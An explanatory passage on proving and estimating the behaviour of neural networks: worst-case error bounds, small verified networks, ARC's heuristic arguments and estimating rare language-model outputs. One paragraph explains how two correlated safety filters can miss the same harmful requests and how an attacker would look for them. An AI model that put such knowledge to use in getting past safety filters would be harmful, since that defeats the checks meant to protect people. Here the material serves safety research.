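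The main obstacle is the error from whatever an explanation of the model leaves out. Attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices together. If a proof replaces each matrix with a simple approximation, the errors are small, but nobody has a short explanation of why they don't reinforce each other. The calculation therefore has to use the worst case, in which they do, and the resulting error is orders of magnitude larger than the real one.

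Later work covers harder tasks but not large models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. It explains one layer as approximating an integral and aims for bounds that can be computed in time proportional to the number of parameters. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proves accuracy bounds for networks that combine two ways of reordering four or five objects. Five objects have 120 orders, which makes 14,400 pairs, so it is easy to test them all. At this size, the proofs are mainly useful as tests of the explanations.

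According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck for larger models is that people have had to write these proofs by hand. AI provers may well remove this bottleneck, but they can't provide a short explanation of the leftover errors if none exists. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* applies to GPT-2, which has about 15,000 times as many parameters as the networks Gross and colleagues studied, but its results hold only in a small neighbourhood of each input.

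### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way around the leftover errors is to assume a typical case instead of the worst one. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their project, has worked on this idea, which it calls *heuristic arguments*. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set it out in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022).

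Small errors can line up, as the effects of pixel changes do in an adversarial example, or they can mostly cancel. A thousand errors of 0.01 add up to 10 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 0.3 if their signs are random. A proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless someone can show that the errors don't line up, while a heuristic argument uses 0.3 until someone finds a reason to think they do.

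New arguments can therefore overturn the estimate, which can't happen to a valid proof. For example, if two filters each miss one harmful request in 1,000 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same request about once in a million. If someone then discovers that both learned from the same examples and fail on the same requests, the estimate rises a thousandfold, to one in 1,000. An attacker would also look for the requests that both filters miss.

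Researchers hope to estimate the probability of failures too rare for testing to find. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried several methods of estimating the probability of rare outputs from language models with at most four layers. The models were small enough that the researchers could measure the true probabilities with billions of runs. Methods that extrapolated from the models' internal values did better than random testing, but steering the tests towards inputs likely to produce the rare output did better still.
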